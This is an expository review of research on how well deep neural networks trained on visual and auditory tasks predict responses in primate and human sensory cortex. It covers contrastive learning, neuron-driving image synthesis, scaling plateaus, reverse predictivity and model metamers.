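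In *Self-supervised Neural Network Models of Higher Visual Cortex Development*, Zhuang, Yan and colleagues (2019) trained copies of one convolutional network on different tasks that need no labels. Some tasks involved one picture at a time, such as restoring the colours of a grey photograph or working out how two patches of a picture had been arranged. Networks trained on these tasks predicted V4 well but IT poorly. Other tasks involved comparing many pictures, and networks trained on those predicted both areas well.

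The most successful tasks belong to a family called contrastive learning. The network converts each picture into a short list of numbers, which researchers treat as a point in space. In the simplest version, training moves altered copies of one picture, such as crops or recoloured versions, towards the same point and pushes different pictures apart. The version that predicted the brain best, local aggregation, also pulls together different pictures that the network already places near each other. For each picture it minimises

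*L* = −log [ *P*(*C* ∩ *B*) / *P*(*B*) ]

Here *B* is a set of pictures in the same general neighbourhood and *C* is a set of especially close ones. *P* of a set is the probability that the network would identify the picture as a member of that set, and it rises as the points move closer together. The loss falls when the picture moves towards its closest neighbours relative to the rest of the neighbourhood. The formula uses no labels, but pictures of dogs can still end up together because they tend to have more in common with each other than with pictures of cars.

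The network trained this way predicted responses in V4 and IT slightly better than the same network trained with labels. Two years later, Zhuang, Yan and colleagues reported in *Unsupervised neural network models of the ventral visual stream* (2021) that contrastive networks predicted responses in several visual areas as well as or better than the best label-trained ones, with earlier layers matching earlier areas and later layers matching later ones. They also trained networks on noisy, limited video from cameras worn on children's heads, and these networks still developed brain-like representations.

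This removed the objection that a network needs an implausible number of labels to resemble the ventral stream. It also overturned the conclusion that Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte drew from older label-free models. *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation* (Konkle and Alvarez, 2022) later showed the same in people. A network trained only to tell individual images apart matched the human ventral stream as well as networks trained on categories did. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* (Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, 2024) found that units that respond most to particular categories also emerged without labels.

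The choice of task still matters. An autoencoder, which compresses a picture and then tries to rebuild it, also needs no labels, but it predicts only V1 well in the comparisons Yamins presents. Rebuilding a picture trains a network to keep every detail, whereas contrastive learning trains it to give the same description to altered versions of one picture. This second task is much closer to the problem the ventral stream has to solve.

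The label-free networks of 2019 did fall short of label-trained networks in one respect, because their mistakes were less like those of people and monkeys. Zhuang and colleagues narrowed the gap considerably by adding labels for 3% of the pictures, about 36,000, which they considered a realistic number for a child. Their networks still differed significantly from the best label-trained ones.

Experiments on animals and infants have since made it more plausible that the cortex learns without instruction. Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*, recorded from up to 90,000 neurons at once in the visual cortex of mice. Some mice learned tasks for a reward, while others viewed the same images without one. Most of the neural changes that accompanied learning also appeared in the unrewarded mice. The researchers did not test a network against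 those neurons, so the finding supports learning without labels in general, not any particular algorithm. O'Doherty (2025) scanned two-month-old infants and found that networks trained on video from infants' head cameras were better models of the ventral visual cortex in infants, but not in adults.

Yamins's lecture also lists three other biological objections that are still open: standard networks lack feedback connections, they are trained on clean still images, and they learn by backpropagation, which many neuroscientists doubt the brain could carry out. Training on video from children's cameras partly answers the objection about still images. Contrastive learning doesn't address the other two, and the networks in these studies still learn by backpropagation.

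### Images designed to drive neurons

All of these studies tested predictions for images that the experimenters had already chosen. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, used a network to create new images designed to make particular V4 neurons fire in chosen ways. This is a harder test because a model can predict responses to ordinary pictures by relying on features that merely tend to occur together, such as fur and rounded shapes. An artificial image may separate those features, and then the model's prediction should fail.

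The experiment began with an encoding model for each recording site in three macaques. Each model predicted the site's average response to each picture from the activity of AlexNet's units. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, which reuses the data, describes 640 grey pictures of 64 objects on random natural backgrounds. The monkeys viewed each picture between 31 and 51 times.

The researchers could then run the model in reverse. They kept the weights fixed and changed the pixels instead, in small steps that increased a site's predicted response *ŷ*:

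*x* ← *x* + *λ* · ∂*ŷ*/∂*x*

In this formula, *x* is the brightness of one pixel and *λ* is the step size. Many steps produce a pattern that the model predicts will drive the site strongly, though it usually resembles no familiar object. The researchers then showed these patterns to the monkeys.

The patterns pushed the chosen V4 sites beyond their naturally occurring levels of activity. In a second test, the researchers tried to drive one site while keeping the others quiet. This is harder because nearby neurons often respond to similar things, so a pattern that excites one tends to excite its neighbours. Bashivan and colleagues described their control over whole populations as unprecedented but "not yet perfect". Other researchers have since also used image synthesis in V1 and posterior IT, although in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* the neurons' own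 firing guided the search.

This kind of success is hard to explain as a coincidence of which pictures were used. To design an image that excites a V4 neuron more strongly than natural images do, the model has to capture something real about the features the neuron responds to, though it doesn't have to compute them the way the brain does.

### How much of visual cortex the match covers

The vision results establish a limited form of the first step in the argument from sensory cortex to general intelligence. Networks trained only on visual tasks predict much of the activity in V4 and IT during a brief glance, and do so far better than the models they replaced. Results from different measures, species and laboratories support this. However, the 2014 network failed to account for about half of the explainable variance in IT, and later networks' prediction scores levelled off even as the networks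 became more accurate at their tasks.

The monkey studies also used only two or three animals and a few hundred recording sites. Later fMRI studies, such as the one by Höfling and colleagues, covered whole visual areas in more people, but a match at the scale of voxels cannot confirm a match for single cells.

Most of the evidence also comes from the ventral stream. According to *STSBench*, a 2026 collection of recordings from the dorsal stream, comparatively few studies have tested models of that pathway with natural images or video. One of these studies compared networks trained to recognise actions with a network trained to estimate the viewer's own movement, and concluded that the dorsal stream is optimised for estimating self-motion. If that is right, a network that names objects models only one visual pathway, and modelling other parts of visual cortex requires networks trained for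 different purposes.

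## The evidence from hearing

If training on a task makes networks resemble sensory cortex in general, then networks trained on sounds should predict auditory cortex. Researchers have tested this less often than the equivalent prediction for vision, and with fewer recordings. Much of the evidence comes from three studies, all of which rely on fMRI scans of people who heard the same 165 two-second sounds.

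### A network trained on words and music

Kell, Yamins and colleagues (2018), in *A Task-Optimized Neural Network Replicates Human Auditory Behavior, Predicts Brain Responses*, trained a convolutional network to identify which of 587 words occurred in the middle of a two-second clip of speech, and which of 41 genres a two-second clip of music belonged to. They trained it on about five million clips, mixed with background noise such as street sounds or other people talking. They chose the genre task mainly because genre was the only musical label available for millions of recordings.

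The network's input was a cochleagram, a grid that shows how much energy a sound has at each frequency and moment. The filters that produce it imitate the inner ear. A cochleagram can be processed much like a picture, so the network applied its own filters across both time and frequency.

The researchers first trained 180 networks on either the word task or the music task, and the same twelve-layer design did best on both. They then built seven versions that performed both tasks, splitting into separate word and music branches at different depths. Sharing every layer up to the final classification hurt performance, but sharing the first seven made no significant difference. To save units, they chose the latest split that did not hurt performance, which gave seven shared layers followed by five for each task. This layout resembles human auditory cortex, where areas that favour speech and areas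 that favour music are separate and lie outside primary cortex. But two entirely separate networks did just as well, so the result shows that this layout saves units without hurting performance, not that the tasks require it.

Eighteen people did the word task in 26 conditions, one without noise and 25 that combined five kinds of background noise with five noise levels. Another 111 people did the genre task in 21 conditions. The network was about as accurate as the listeners on both tasks. On the word task, the same conditions were hard for both, and the network's accuracy accounted for 92% of the variation in human accuracy across conditions. A simple measure of how much the noise changed the cochleagram accounted for only 37%. The network's confusions between genres matched the listeners' less closely, with a squared correlation of 0.25.

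Kell and colleagues offer two explanations for the similar errors on words. The network may process speech somewhat as people do. Alternatively, the network and people may both be close to the best performance the task allows, in which case any system that good would make similar errors. The researchers could not tell which explanation was right because no other kind of model was accurate enough at the time for comparison.

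To compare the network with the brain, the researchers fitted encoding models to scans of eight people listening to 165 sounds, 113 of which were neither speech nor music. The baseline was the standard model of auditory cortex, a bank of 29,736 fixed spectrotemporal filters. Each filter detects energy that fluctuates at a certain rate over time, at a certain spacing across frequencies, or both. These filters are the auditory counterpart of the edge detectors that serve as a baseline in vision. At the median voxel, the network explained 69.9% of the explainable variance and the filters explained 55.1%. The same network with random weights did worse than the filters, so the network's advantage depended on training.

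The figure of 69.9% also depends on an unusually thorough correction for noise. Noise in the scans affects the responses that the model has to predict, and it also affects the regression weights and therefore the predictions. Kell and colleagues corrected for both:

corrected share = *r*² / (*ρ*ᵧ · *ρ*ₚ)

Here *r* is the correlation between measured and predicted responses, *ρ*ᵧ is the reliability of the measurements and *ρ*ₚ is the reliability of the predictions. If *r* is 0.7, *ρ*ᵧ is 0.8 and *ρ*ₚ is 0.9, the explained variance is 61% when corrected only for the measurements and 68% when corrected for both. Many studies leave out the second correction, which is one reason not to conclude that networks model auditory cortex better than they model monkey IT, where the 2014 network explained 48.5%. Another reason is that the auditory figure comes from voxels and the IT figure from electrodes.

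The order of the layers also roughly matched the organization of the cortex. Intermediate layers best predicted primary auditory cortex, and deeper layers best predicted the areas around it. This pattern disappeared in the network with random weights. It remained when the researchers left out speech and music, so it does not depend on the areas that favour those sounds.

In vision, by contrast, early layers best match primary cortex. Kell and colleagues suggest that sound goes through more processing before it reaches the cortex, so primary auditory cortex comes later in auditory processing than V1 does in visual processing. If so, the early layers of auditory networks should correspond to stages below the cortex. Consistent with this, *Dissecting neural computations in the human auditory pathway using deep neural networks* (Li, Anumanchipalli and colleagues, 2023) found that the layers of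 speech networks correlated with activity all along the route from the auditory nerve to the speech areas of the cortex.

The network's deeper layers responded more to sounds that keep changing than to steady, noise-like sounds. This gave the researchers a new pattern to look for in the brain scans, and they found it in nonprimary cortex but not in primary cortex.

### Which audio networks predict the cortex

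Kell and colleagues had tested one family of networks on one set of scans. In *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses*, Tuckute, Feather and colleagues (2023) compared 19 trained networks with scans of the original eight listeners and 20 new ones. Engineers had built nine of the networks for purposes such as transcribing speech, separating speakers or captioning sounds. The researchers made the other ten by training each of two convolutional designs to recognize words, speakers, sound events, music genres, or the first three together.

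Fifteen of the 19 networks predicted auditory cortex better than the spectrotemporal filters did, including all ten of the researchers' own networks and five of the nine from outside. The two outside networks that did about as well as the researchers' own had both learned to label sound events in YouTube clips. Three speech recognisers (Wav2Vec2, S2T and DeepSpeech2) did worse than all of the researchers' main networks. Because the outside networks differed in design, task and training sounds, Tuckute and colleagues could not say why four of them did worse than the filters. These failures show that a network can learn an auditory task well from a lot of data and still be a poor model of auditory cortex.

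Clean training data may be part of the explanation, since engineers often train speech recognisers on recordings without background noise. Tuckute and colleagues tested this by retraining both of their network designs to recognise words and speakers without background noise. Predictions of brain responses got worse for both designs, both tasks and both groups of listeners, even for the responses that favour music or pitch. People nearly always hear sounds against some background, and a network apparently needs to train with background noise to develop features similar to theirs.

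The researchers could better isolate the effect of the task because three of their tasks used the same clips and differed only in the labels. In each clip, a person spoke over a background sound, and the network learned to name the word, the speaker or the background event. Networks trained on speech tasks generally best predicted responses that favour speech, while networks trained on sound events best predicted responses that favour pitch or music. Networks trained on all three tasks predicted each type of response about as well as the best single-task network, and one of them gave the best predictions overall.

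That network also captured differences within each category of sound. It explained 51.9% of the variance in the speech-selective response among speech sounds alone, and 53.5% of the variance in the music-selective response among musical sounds alone. Category labels alone would explain none of this variance, much as they could not account for the match with IT.

The correspondence between layers and areas also held up. In the 15 networks that beat the filters, the layer that best predicted nonprimary cortex nearly always came later than the layer that best predicted primary cortex. When the researchers shuffled each network's learned weights within its layers, this order disappeared and every network predicted less well than the filters. But the correspondence was too coarse to distinguish the areas in front of, beside and behind primary cortex from one another, and regression and RSA agreed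 only weakly about which layer matched which area. The order also does not prove that sound passes through these areas one after another. Recordings from the frontal and temporal lobes, published by Hullett, Leonard and colleagues in 2025, suggest that some speech processing runs in parallel.

The apparent match depends on the measure. With regression, most of the networks explained between 60% and 75% of the explainable variance. With RSA, they were only slightly better than the filters and remained far below the noise ceiling. This may be partly because the RSA pooled all of auditory cortex, and no single layer is likely to match all of it. It may also be because RSA, unlike regression, is affected by network features that the brain lacks. Networks do have such features, which sometimes lead them to treat sounds as equivalent when people hear them as completely different.

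### Better networks and better predictions

In hearing, as in the early work on vision, networks that do their tasks better also tend to predict the brain better. Kell and colleagues tested 57 designs at 14 points during training, for a total of 798 networks. The correlation between accuracy and the variance explained in auditory cortex was 0.87 for networks trained to recognize words and 0.85 for those trained to recognize musical genres. Many of these networks were early in their training, so the result is mainly evidence that learning a task improves how well a network predicts the brain. It is weaker evidence on whether an excellent network is a better model than a good one.

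*Better audio representations are more brain-like* (Pepino, Riera and colleagues, 2025) addressed this with 36 trained networks and the same two sets of scans. The newest networks had learned without labels, by filling in hidden parts of recordings. Those trained on a mixture of speech, music and everyday sounds predicted activity in the cortex better than the more specialised networks from 2023. Further training on labels made no significant difference. The researchers also followed one network through its training and found that its similarity to the brain rose early, although the training used no brain data. Labels therefore seem no more necessary for models of hearing than for models of vision.

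The researchers then tested all 36 networks on six tasks: identifying musical notes, music genres, spoken commands, the emotion in a voice, and two kinds of everyday sound. They averaged each network's results into one score and correlated the scores with brain alignment. They also repeated the analysis without the four networks that did worst on the tasks.

| Measure and listeners | All 36 networks | Without the weakest four |
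|---|---|---|
| Regression, 8 people | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Regression, 20 people | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| RSA, 8 people | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| RSA, 20 people | 0.84 | 0.50 |

With all the networks included, every correlation between task performance and the regression and RSA scores is above 0.8. Four networks that perform poorly raise these correlations considerably. Among the other networks, the relation is much weaker. Task performance accounts for about half of the variation in their regression scores and between a fifth and a quarter of the variation in their RSA scores.

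The correlation between regression scores and accuracy also depends on the task. Among the better networks, it was about 0.66 for everyday sounds, 0.4 for emotion in speech and only 0.22 for spoken commands. Variety in the training sounds may therefore raise both regression scores and accuracy. A network trained on many kinds of sound will probably do better on varied tasks, and also at predicting scans of people who heard varied sounds. Pepino and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of sounds may favour such networks.

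The Dasheng family of networks already departs from the trend. It does well on the tasks but predicts auditory cortex less well than the other recent networks. It learned from 272,000 hours of audio, compared with about 11,000 for the main version of its competitor EnCodecMAE. Pepino and colleagues suspect the cause is Dasheng's training data, which came mostly from videos chosen because the sound closely matched the picture. Such videos probably contain too little of the rain, chatter and background music that people hear every day.

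### Why the trend in hearing may not last

In vision, prediction scores stopped rising while networks kept getting more accurate. None of the hearing studies tested why the two senses differ in this way, but there are three plausible reasons.

The most likely explanation is that audio networks are at an earlier stage than image networks. The visual trend of 2014 came from thousands of small networks, most far worse than people at recognising objects. When a field's networks range from poor to good, almost anything that makes them more competent also makes them more like the brain. In 2023 Tuckute and colleagues could find only nine suitable audio networks from outside their laboratory, whereas an analysis of Brain-Score a year later had full results for 80 image networks. The looser relation among the better audio networks, and the example of Dasheng, are what one would expect if audio networks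 were approaching the same plateau as image networks, some years later.

The small number of sounds is another possible explanation. Both groups of listeners heard the same 165 clips, so agreement between the groups shows that the result holds for new people, but not that it holds for new sounds. A small set that includes speech, music and everyday noises also tests broad distinctions more than fine ones. Tuckute and colleagues note that a larger set might separate the networks better, and it could reveal that the most accurate ones have stopped improving as models of the brain.

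fMRI may hide a plateau too, whereas much of the evidence from vision comes from electrodes. If the most accurate audio networks use features that individual neurons do not, averaging over a whole voxel could conceal the difference. Finer recordings do support the basic match. Ahmed, Downer and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks explain spiking activity in auditory cortex*, found that networks trained on speech could predict spikes in the auditory cortex of squirrel monkeys in time steps of 50 milliseconds or less. At some recording sites the networks explained nearly all of the explainable variance. But a good match at this scale is a separate matter from whether better networks match better.

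A convincing test would compare competent networks trained on similar sounds. It would use many more clips, and electrode recordings as well as brain scans. Without such a test, the correlations above 0.8 are weak evidence that audio systems will become steadily more like the brain as they improve.

### Following a voice or a melody

The fMRI studies reduce each two-second sound to a single number per voxel and average the network's activity over the same period. They therefore test what a listener's brain registers about a brief sound, and are the auditory equivalent of experiments on core object recognition. Much of ordinary hearing depends on sound heard earlier. A listener recognises a theme when it returns after several minutes, or understands a sentence because of what someone said before it. A network with a two-second input has no access to the earlier sound. Kell and colleagues note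 that their model also lacks realistic changes over time, the listener's goals and the listener's state of arousal. They suggest that adding these may require feedback connections or some form of attention.

*Representational Alignment between Deep Neural Networks and Human Brain in Speech Processing* (Luo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used longer recordings. Twenty people listened to 16 clips of speech, each about a minute long and mixed with noise from roads or playgrounds, while they watched a video of a noisy scene. The researchers recorded EEG, estimated the response to each of several features of the clips, and compared these responses with the layers of AV-HuBERT, a transformer that processes sound and video together. Responses to the loudness of the speech and of the noise were more like the shallower layers, while responses to the start of each word and to how unexpected the word was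 were more like the deeper ones. After the network was trained further on noisy speech, the word features began to dominate at layer 6 instead of layer 9.

This extends the finding about the order of layers to continuous speech and to a method with precise timing. But these comparisons used responses that the researchers had simulated from the features, so they partly reflect which features each layer contains. The match with the EEG itself was less robust. Every layer matched when the video fitted the noise. When the video did not fit, only the first layer of the original network matched, and no layer did after the extra training. People had to understand the same speech whether or not the video fitted the noise.

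The background noise in that experiment contained no speech, so listeners did not have to choose between voices. Griffith, Hess and McDermott (2026) studied that choice in *Optimized feature gains explain and predict successes and failures*. They trained a network to recognise one speaker's words among other sounds, after a cue indicated which voice to follow. The network received sound from two ears and could amplify features of the chosen voice by multiplying the activity of its units by adjustable factors, called gains. Although the researchers did not fit the network to human data, it matched people's performance across a wide range of conditions. It appeared to select the voice by both its sound and its location.

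Neurons in auditory cortex also respond more strongly to features of a sound that a person or animal is attending to. MIT News describes the study as the first to show that this boost is enough to explain how the brain follows one voice in a crowd. The experiment shows only that the boost is enough for a network to match human performance, and the brain may combine it with other mechanisms. The experimenter also gives the network its cue, whereas a person at a party decides whom to listen to and when to switch.

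## Where networks and sensory cortex differ

Networks in 2014 explained about half of the explainable variance in IT, and today's networks do little better. *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (Mineault, 2026) lists this as the first of four gaps between networks and the brain, in reply to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. That hypothesis holds that networks trained on enough varied data all converge on the same representation, which may also be the brain's.

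Besides leaving some variance in cortical responses unexplained, a network may contain features that the cortex lacks, or it may treat two stimuli as the same when people find them completely different. An encoding model can score highly in both cases, so researchers have had to devise other tests.

### Early evidence of limits

Researchers found limits to the match within a few years. *Large-Scale, High-Resolution Comparison of the Core Visual Object Recognition Behavior* (Rajalingham, Issa and colleagues, 2018) compared the mistakes of people, monkeys and leading convolutional networks. The networks tended to confuse the same pairs of objects as people and monkeys did, but the individual pictures that were hard for people and monkeys were not the same ones that were hard for the networks. Simple properties of the pictures did not explain this difference, and simple changes to the networks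 did not remove it.

*Limits to Visual Representational Correspondence between Convolutional Neural Networks and the Human Brain* (Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam, 2021) used RSA to compare 14 networks with fMRI scans. For pictures of real objects, some networks matched the early visual areas as well as the noise in the scans allowed, but none fully matched the higher areas. For artificial objects, no network fully matched the early or the higher areas. The networks were trained on photographs of real things, so their match with the brain may depend partly on test pictures resembling the training pictures.

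### What more training and more data add

If the networks of 2014 were simply too small or had seen too few pictures, the remaining gap should shrink as both grow. Gokce and colleagues tested this with more than 600 networks and eight sets of recordings, which included electrode recordings from monkeys and fMRI, EEG and MEG from people. They fitted a curve to the scores:

*S* = *E* − *A*(*X* + *X*₀)⁻ᵏ

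*S* is the corrected correlation. *X* is the quantity that increases, which can be the number of training pictures, the number of weights in the network or the amount of computing. As *X* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and *S* approaches *E*, the plateau. *A* sets the size of the shortfall below the plateau, and *k* sets how quickly the shortfall shrinks. *X*₀ keeps the curve nearly flat while *X* is very small, because a barely trained network already predicts something. The researchers left out *X*₀ where the simpler curve fitted better.

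If *k* is 0.3 and a network scores 0.10 below its plateau, *E*, ten times as many training pictures would halve the shortfall to 0.05, and a hundred times as many would reduce it to about 0.025. More pictures would never raise the score above *E*, even if *E* is well below 1.

Scores levelled off in all eight datasets. Adding training pictures helped more than adding weights. The researchers fitted the curves to networks trained on at most 1.4 million pictures, then found that a dozen others, some trained on as many as 2.2 billion, followed the same curves. Architecture mattered mainly when training data were scarce. CORnet-S, whose four blocks stand for V1, V2, V4 and IT, scored well after very little training, while transformers scored poorly. With more training, the transformers caught up and sometimes overtook it.

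One of the eight datasets comes from the experiment that Yamins and colleagues used in 2014, so it allows a rough comparison across twelve years. Even after extra training on brain recordings, a small vision transformer scored 0.724 on it, averaged over V4 and IT, which corresponds to about 52% of the explainable variance. The 2014 network explained about half in each area. The regressions differ, so small differences mean little, but there is no sign of a large advance.

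Gokce and colleagues also trained networks directly on brain recordings. They fitted the regression from a network to the recordings and froze it, then adjusted the network's weights to reduce the prediction error. They alternated this with ordinary training on ImageNet to preserve the network's ability to recognise objects. The small transformer's average score across all eight datasets rose from 0.529 to 0.535, and its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. A larger transformer's score rose from 0.539 to 0.547, while convolutional networks gained little.

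These gains are real, though small. Training on one dataset usually raised scores on the others, even those recorded with a different kind of instrument, and the benefit largely disappeared when the researchers shuffled which response went with which picture. Scores were still rising when all the recordings had been used. Gokce and colleagues infer that the plateau results from what ordinary training teaches a network, not from a fixed limit of its architecture. But the small transformer's gain of 0.006 closed only about 1% of the distance between its original score and a perfect one.

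Fitting the regression on more recordings produced much larger gains. Scores rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of picture-response pairs, so each tenfold increase added about the same amount. For four of the datasets, the fitted curves reach a perfect score of 1. For the largest set of monkey recordings they level off above about 0.9, and for one large fMRI dataset at about 0.8.

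Fitting the regression on more pictures brings its weights closer to the best ones the layer allows, but it does not make the network's representation more like the brain's. The network's own weights stay fixed, so a given picture produces the same activity in every unit whether the researchers fit the regression on 500 pictures or 20,000.

Part of the apparent gap in small datasets therefore comes from a shortage of data rather than a fault in the network. But a curve that heads towards 1 is not evidence that the network closely resembles cortex. The curve is extrapolated far beyond the available data, and a layer with tens of thousands of varied features may be able to fit almost any response.

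### The most accurate classifiers

*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) argues that the most accurate networks have become worse models of vision. On Brain-Score, networks predicted IT better as their ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70%, but worse as it rose further. At about 70% accuracy, the best networks explained roughly half of the variance.

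Because anyone can submit a network to Brain-Score, this pattern might reflect which networks people chose to submit. Linsley and colleagues therefore tested hundreds of networks from a standard library that covers a decade of computer vision. They compared the networks with recordings from posterior IT, made while monkeys looked at different parts of natural images. As the networks' accuracy increased, their match to IT again rose and then fell. About 30% of these networks recognised objects as accurately as people, and four did better than people. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, matched IT no better than MobileNetV3 from 2019.

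Among the less accurate networks, the match to IT tended to improve with accuracy and the amount of training data. Among the more accurate ones, none of the design or training features the researchers examined made a difference, including the number of layers, the architecture and the variety of the training data.

They then compared the parts of a picture that networks and people rely on. In an online game called ClickMe, people highlighted the parts of a photograph they thought were most useful for recognising the object. For each network, the researchers mapped which pixels most affected its decision and correlated that map with the human one. The best match came from a network that had undergone adversarial training, whose maps accounted for about half of the variance in the human maps. Adversarial training teaches a network to answer correctly even when an image has been changed, too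 slightly for people to notice, to make the network give the wrong answer. More accurate networks matched the human maps less well, often because they relied on backgrounds, textures or even watermarks.

Linsley and colleagues agree with Gokce and colleagues that the match improves with accuracy among mediocre networks but improves very little, if at all, among the best ones, whatever their architecture. They disagree about whether the match then falls. Among ImageNet-trained networks with at least 40% accuracy, Gokce and colleagues still found a positive correlation of 0.67 between accuracy and average brain alignment.

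Both findings can be true, because networks between 40% and 70% accuracy could produce a positive correlation even if the match were flat or falling above 70%. The analyses also differ. Linsley and colleagues drew their trend through the best-matching networks at each level of accuracy and looked only at IT, whereas Gokce and colleagues included every network and averaged over many brain areas.

The plateau is better established than the decline, although Mineault thinks researchers have replicated the decline many times. Either result undermines the expectation that machine vision will become more like the brain simply by getting better. Networks have reached human accuracy on ImageNet, but they match IT no more closely than much weaker networks did.

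The evidence from human behaviour is more mixed. Mineault cites a 2025 study by Gokce and Schrimpf in which networks trained on more data continued to behave more like people, even after their match with neurons had levelled off. This need not conflict with the ClickMe result, because a network can make the same mistakes as people while relying on different parts of the image.

### Predicting the network from the brain

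Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, reversed the usual encoding model and used neurons in the IT of macaques to predict each unit of a network:

*ẑ*ⱼ = *c*ⱼ + Σᵢ *γ*ᵢⱼ*y*ᵢ

Here *y*ᵢ is the response of neuron *i*, *γ*ᵢⱼ is the weight fitted to it, *c*ⱼ is a constant, and *ẑ*ⱼ is the predicted output of unit *j*.

Suppose a network has two units that respond to an object's shape and one that responds to the grass behind it, while the neurons respond only to shape. A regression from the network's units can predict the neurons perfectly, because it gives the grass unit a weight of zero. A regression from the neurons can predict the two shape units but not the grass unit. Reverse prediction therefore detects extra features that the usual score misses.

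The pictures showed ten kinds of object, such as bears, faces and chairs. According to York University's announcement of the study, *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), 1,320 were natural or realistic synthetic images and 300 were in other styles, such as outlines and drawings. Networks that explained about half of the variance in IT often contained units that the IT neurons could not predict. When Muzellec and Kar predicted one monkey's neurons from another's, the predictions worked about equally well in both directions.

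Electrodes reach only a tiny share of IT, so the recorded neurons might fail to predict a network unit because the neurons that carry the same information were not among them. In the comparison between monkeys, however, a similar sample was enough to predict another monkey's recorded neurons, so small samples do not always produce an asymmetry. A much larger sample might still predict more of the network's units.

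*Beyond One-Way Mapping* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) also found that the units IT predicted well were better than those it predicted worst at predicting how well people and monkeys distinguished objects. A network's extra features may help it classify photographs, but they seem to contribute less to making its behaviour resemble that of people and monkeys.

This asymmetry is the second gap on Mineault's list. It seems to conflict with a 2025 finding by Chen and Bonner that networks and brains share a small number of universal dimensions, or patterns of variation across pictures. Mineault suggests that both findings are right. The shared dimensions account for much of the variation in a network's activity, and Chen and Bonner's method gives such dimensions the most weight. A network can also have many other dimensions that each vary only a little, which that method would barely detect.

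The match also depends on what the animal is doing. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* used the same 1,320 images with two monkeys, which either just looked at them or had to tell objects apart. The researchers expected 38 networks, all optimised for object recognition, to predict IT better during the task, but the networks predicted it less well. The researchers attribute this to recurrent processing, in which signals pass back and forth between neurons instead of only forwards. Most published scores come from monkeys that were just looking, so they may overstate how well networks match the brain when an animal is using what it sees.

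### Model metamers

In the study of colour, metamers are lights that look identical but differ in physical make-up. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to networks in *Model Metamers Reveal Divergent Invariances between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*. A model metamer is an artificial picture or sound that produces nearly the same activity in one layer of a network as a natural one.

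To make one, the researchers recorded the layer's response to a natural stimulus *x*₀. They then started from noise and adjusted the pixels or the sound wave *x*, step by step, to reduce the difference:

*D* = Σⱼ (*z*ⱼ(*x*) − *z*ⱼ(*x*₀))²

Here *z*ⱼ is the output of unit *j*. When *D* is close to zero, the later layers receive almost the same input for both stimuli, so the network gives the same answer. If the layer discards the same information as human perception, people should also recognise the artificial stimulus. It may still look or sound different from the original, since the brain may retain details the network has lost.

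The researchers asked people to name the objects in pictures and the words in recordings. Metamers made from a network's late layers were often completely unrecognisable, although the network classified each one as it did the original. A picture might look like coloured noise to a person, for example. This happened in both vision and hearing, and with networks trained with or without labels.

Other networks also often failed to recognise these metamers. People were better at recognising the metamers that other networks recognised more often. This suggests that each network learns to ignore some differences that the task does not require it to ignore, and that these differences vary between networks.

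Reverse prediction identifies network units that respond to something the recorded IT neurons do not represent, whereas an unrecognisable metamer means that the network has ignored something people need for recognition. A high encoding score can miss this second fault, because natural test pictures rarely separate the features a network uses from those people use. Feather and colleagues found that networks with better scores on standard brain benchmarks did not reliably produce more recognisable metamers.

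Artificial images can also distinguish networks that seem equally good. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes leading networks that appeared to predict monkeys' neurons equally well, until researchers used each network to make images intended to control the neurons' firing precisely. Bashivan and colleagues had shown in 2019 that AlexNet could be used to control V4 neurons in this way. Such control is evidence for the network that was used, but not necessarily for others with the same prediction score.

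### Whether better training can close the gap

A common reply is that these differences come from how engineers train networks. Most networks learn from still photographs from the internet, and their training doesn't reward them for using the same features as a monkey or a person. Better training data, or training on brain recordings, might close the gap.

More training of the usual kind does not seem to be enough, since scores level off. Changing the task has not helped much either, as networks trained without labels and networks trained to match pictures with captions reached similar plateaus. Gokce and colleagues also tested a network trained on video and a model that handles both pictures and language. Each model's scores varied by dataset, but overall they were close to those of ordinary image networks.

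Training on brain recordings has helped only slightly so far. The largest dataset of monkey recordings that Gokce and colleagues used covers about 22,000 pictures, far fewer than the million or so in ImageNet. Much larger sets of recordings might produce larger gains, but there is no evidence yet that they would close the gap.

Training networks with human judgements has been more promising. Linsley and colleagues trained networks to classify photographs using the parts that ClickMe players had highlighted, a method they call harmonization. The networks became significantly better at predicting activity in IT, and the small image changes needed to fool them became more like those that affect people. This is good evidence that deep networks can learn features closer to the brain's. But people had to indicate which features to use, so the result does not support the idea that learning to recognise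 objects is enough to produce such features.

In *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026) tried to correct the asymmetry that Muzellec and Kar had found. They trained a network with contrastive learning and added a penalty that controlled how its activity was spread over dimensions. If the dimensions are ranked by how much of the variation they carry, the *i*-th dimension's share is roughly proportional to *i*⁻ᵃ, so a larger *a* concentrates the variation in fewer dimensions.

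With the largest values of *a*, the share of variance that IT neurons explained in the network's units rose from 12% to 29%. The network's predictions of IT got worse. Kostousov and colleagues call this loss modest, but their combined score suggests otherwise. For forward and reverse scores *F* and *R*, it is

*B* = 2*FR* / (*F* + *R*)

The combined score rose from about 20% to 31%. Judging from these rounded figures, the forward score fell from roughly 50% or 60% to about 33%. The network became easier to predict from the brain partly because it represented fewer things, and it also lost some of what it shared with IT. The best results came when *a* was between 1.2 and 1.6, but the V1 recordings Mineault cites, from mice and macaques, give a value near 1. A better reverse score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a network has become more like the cortex in other respects.

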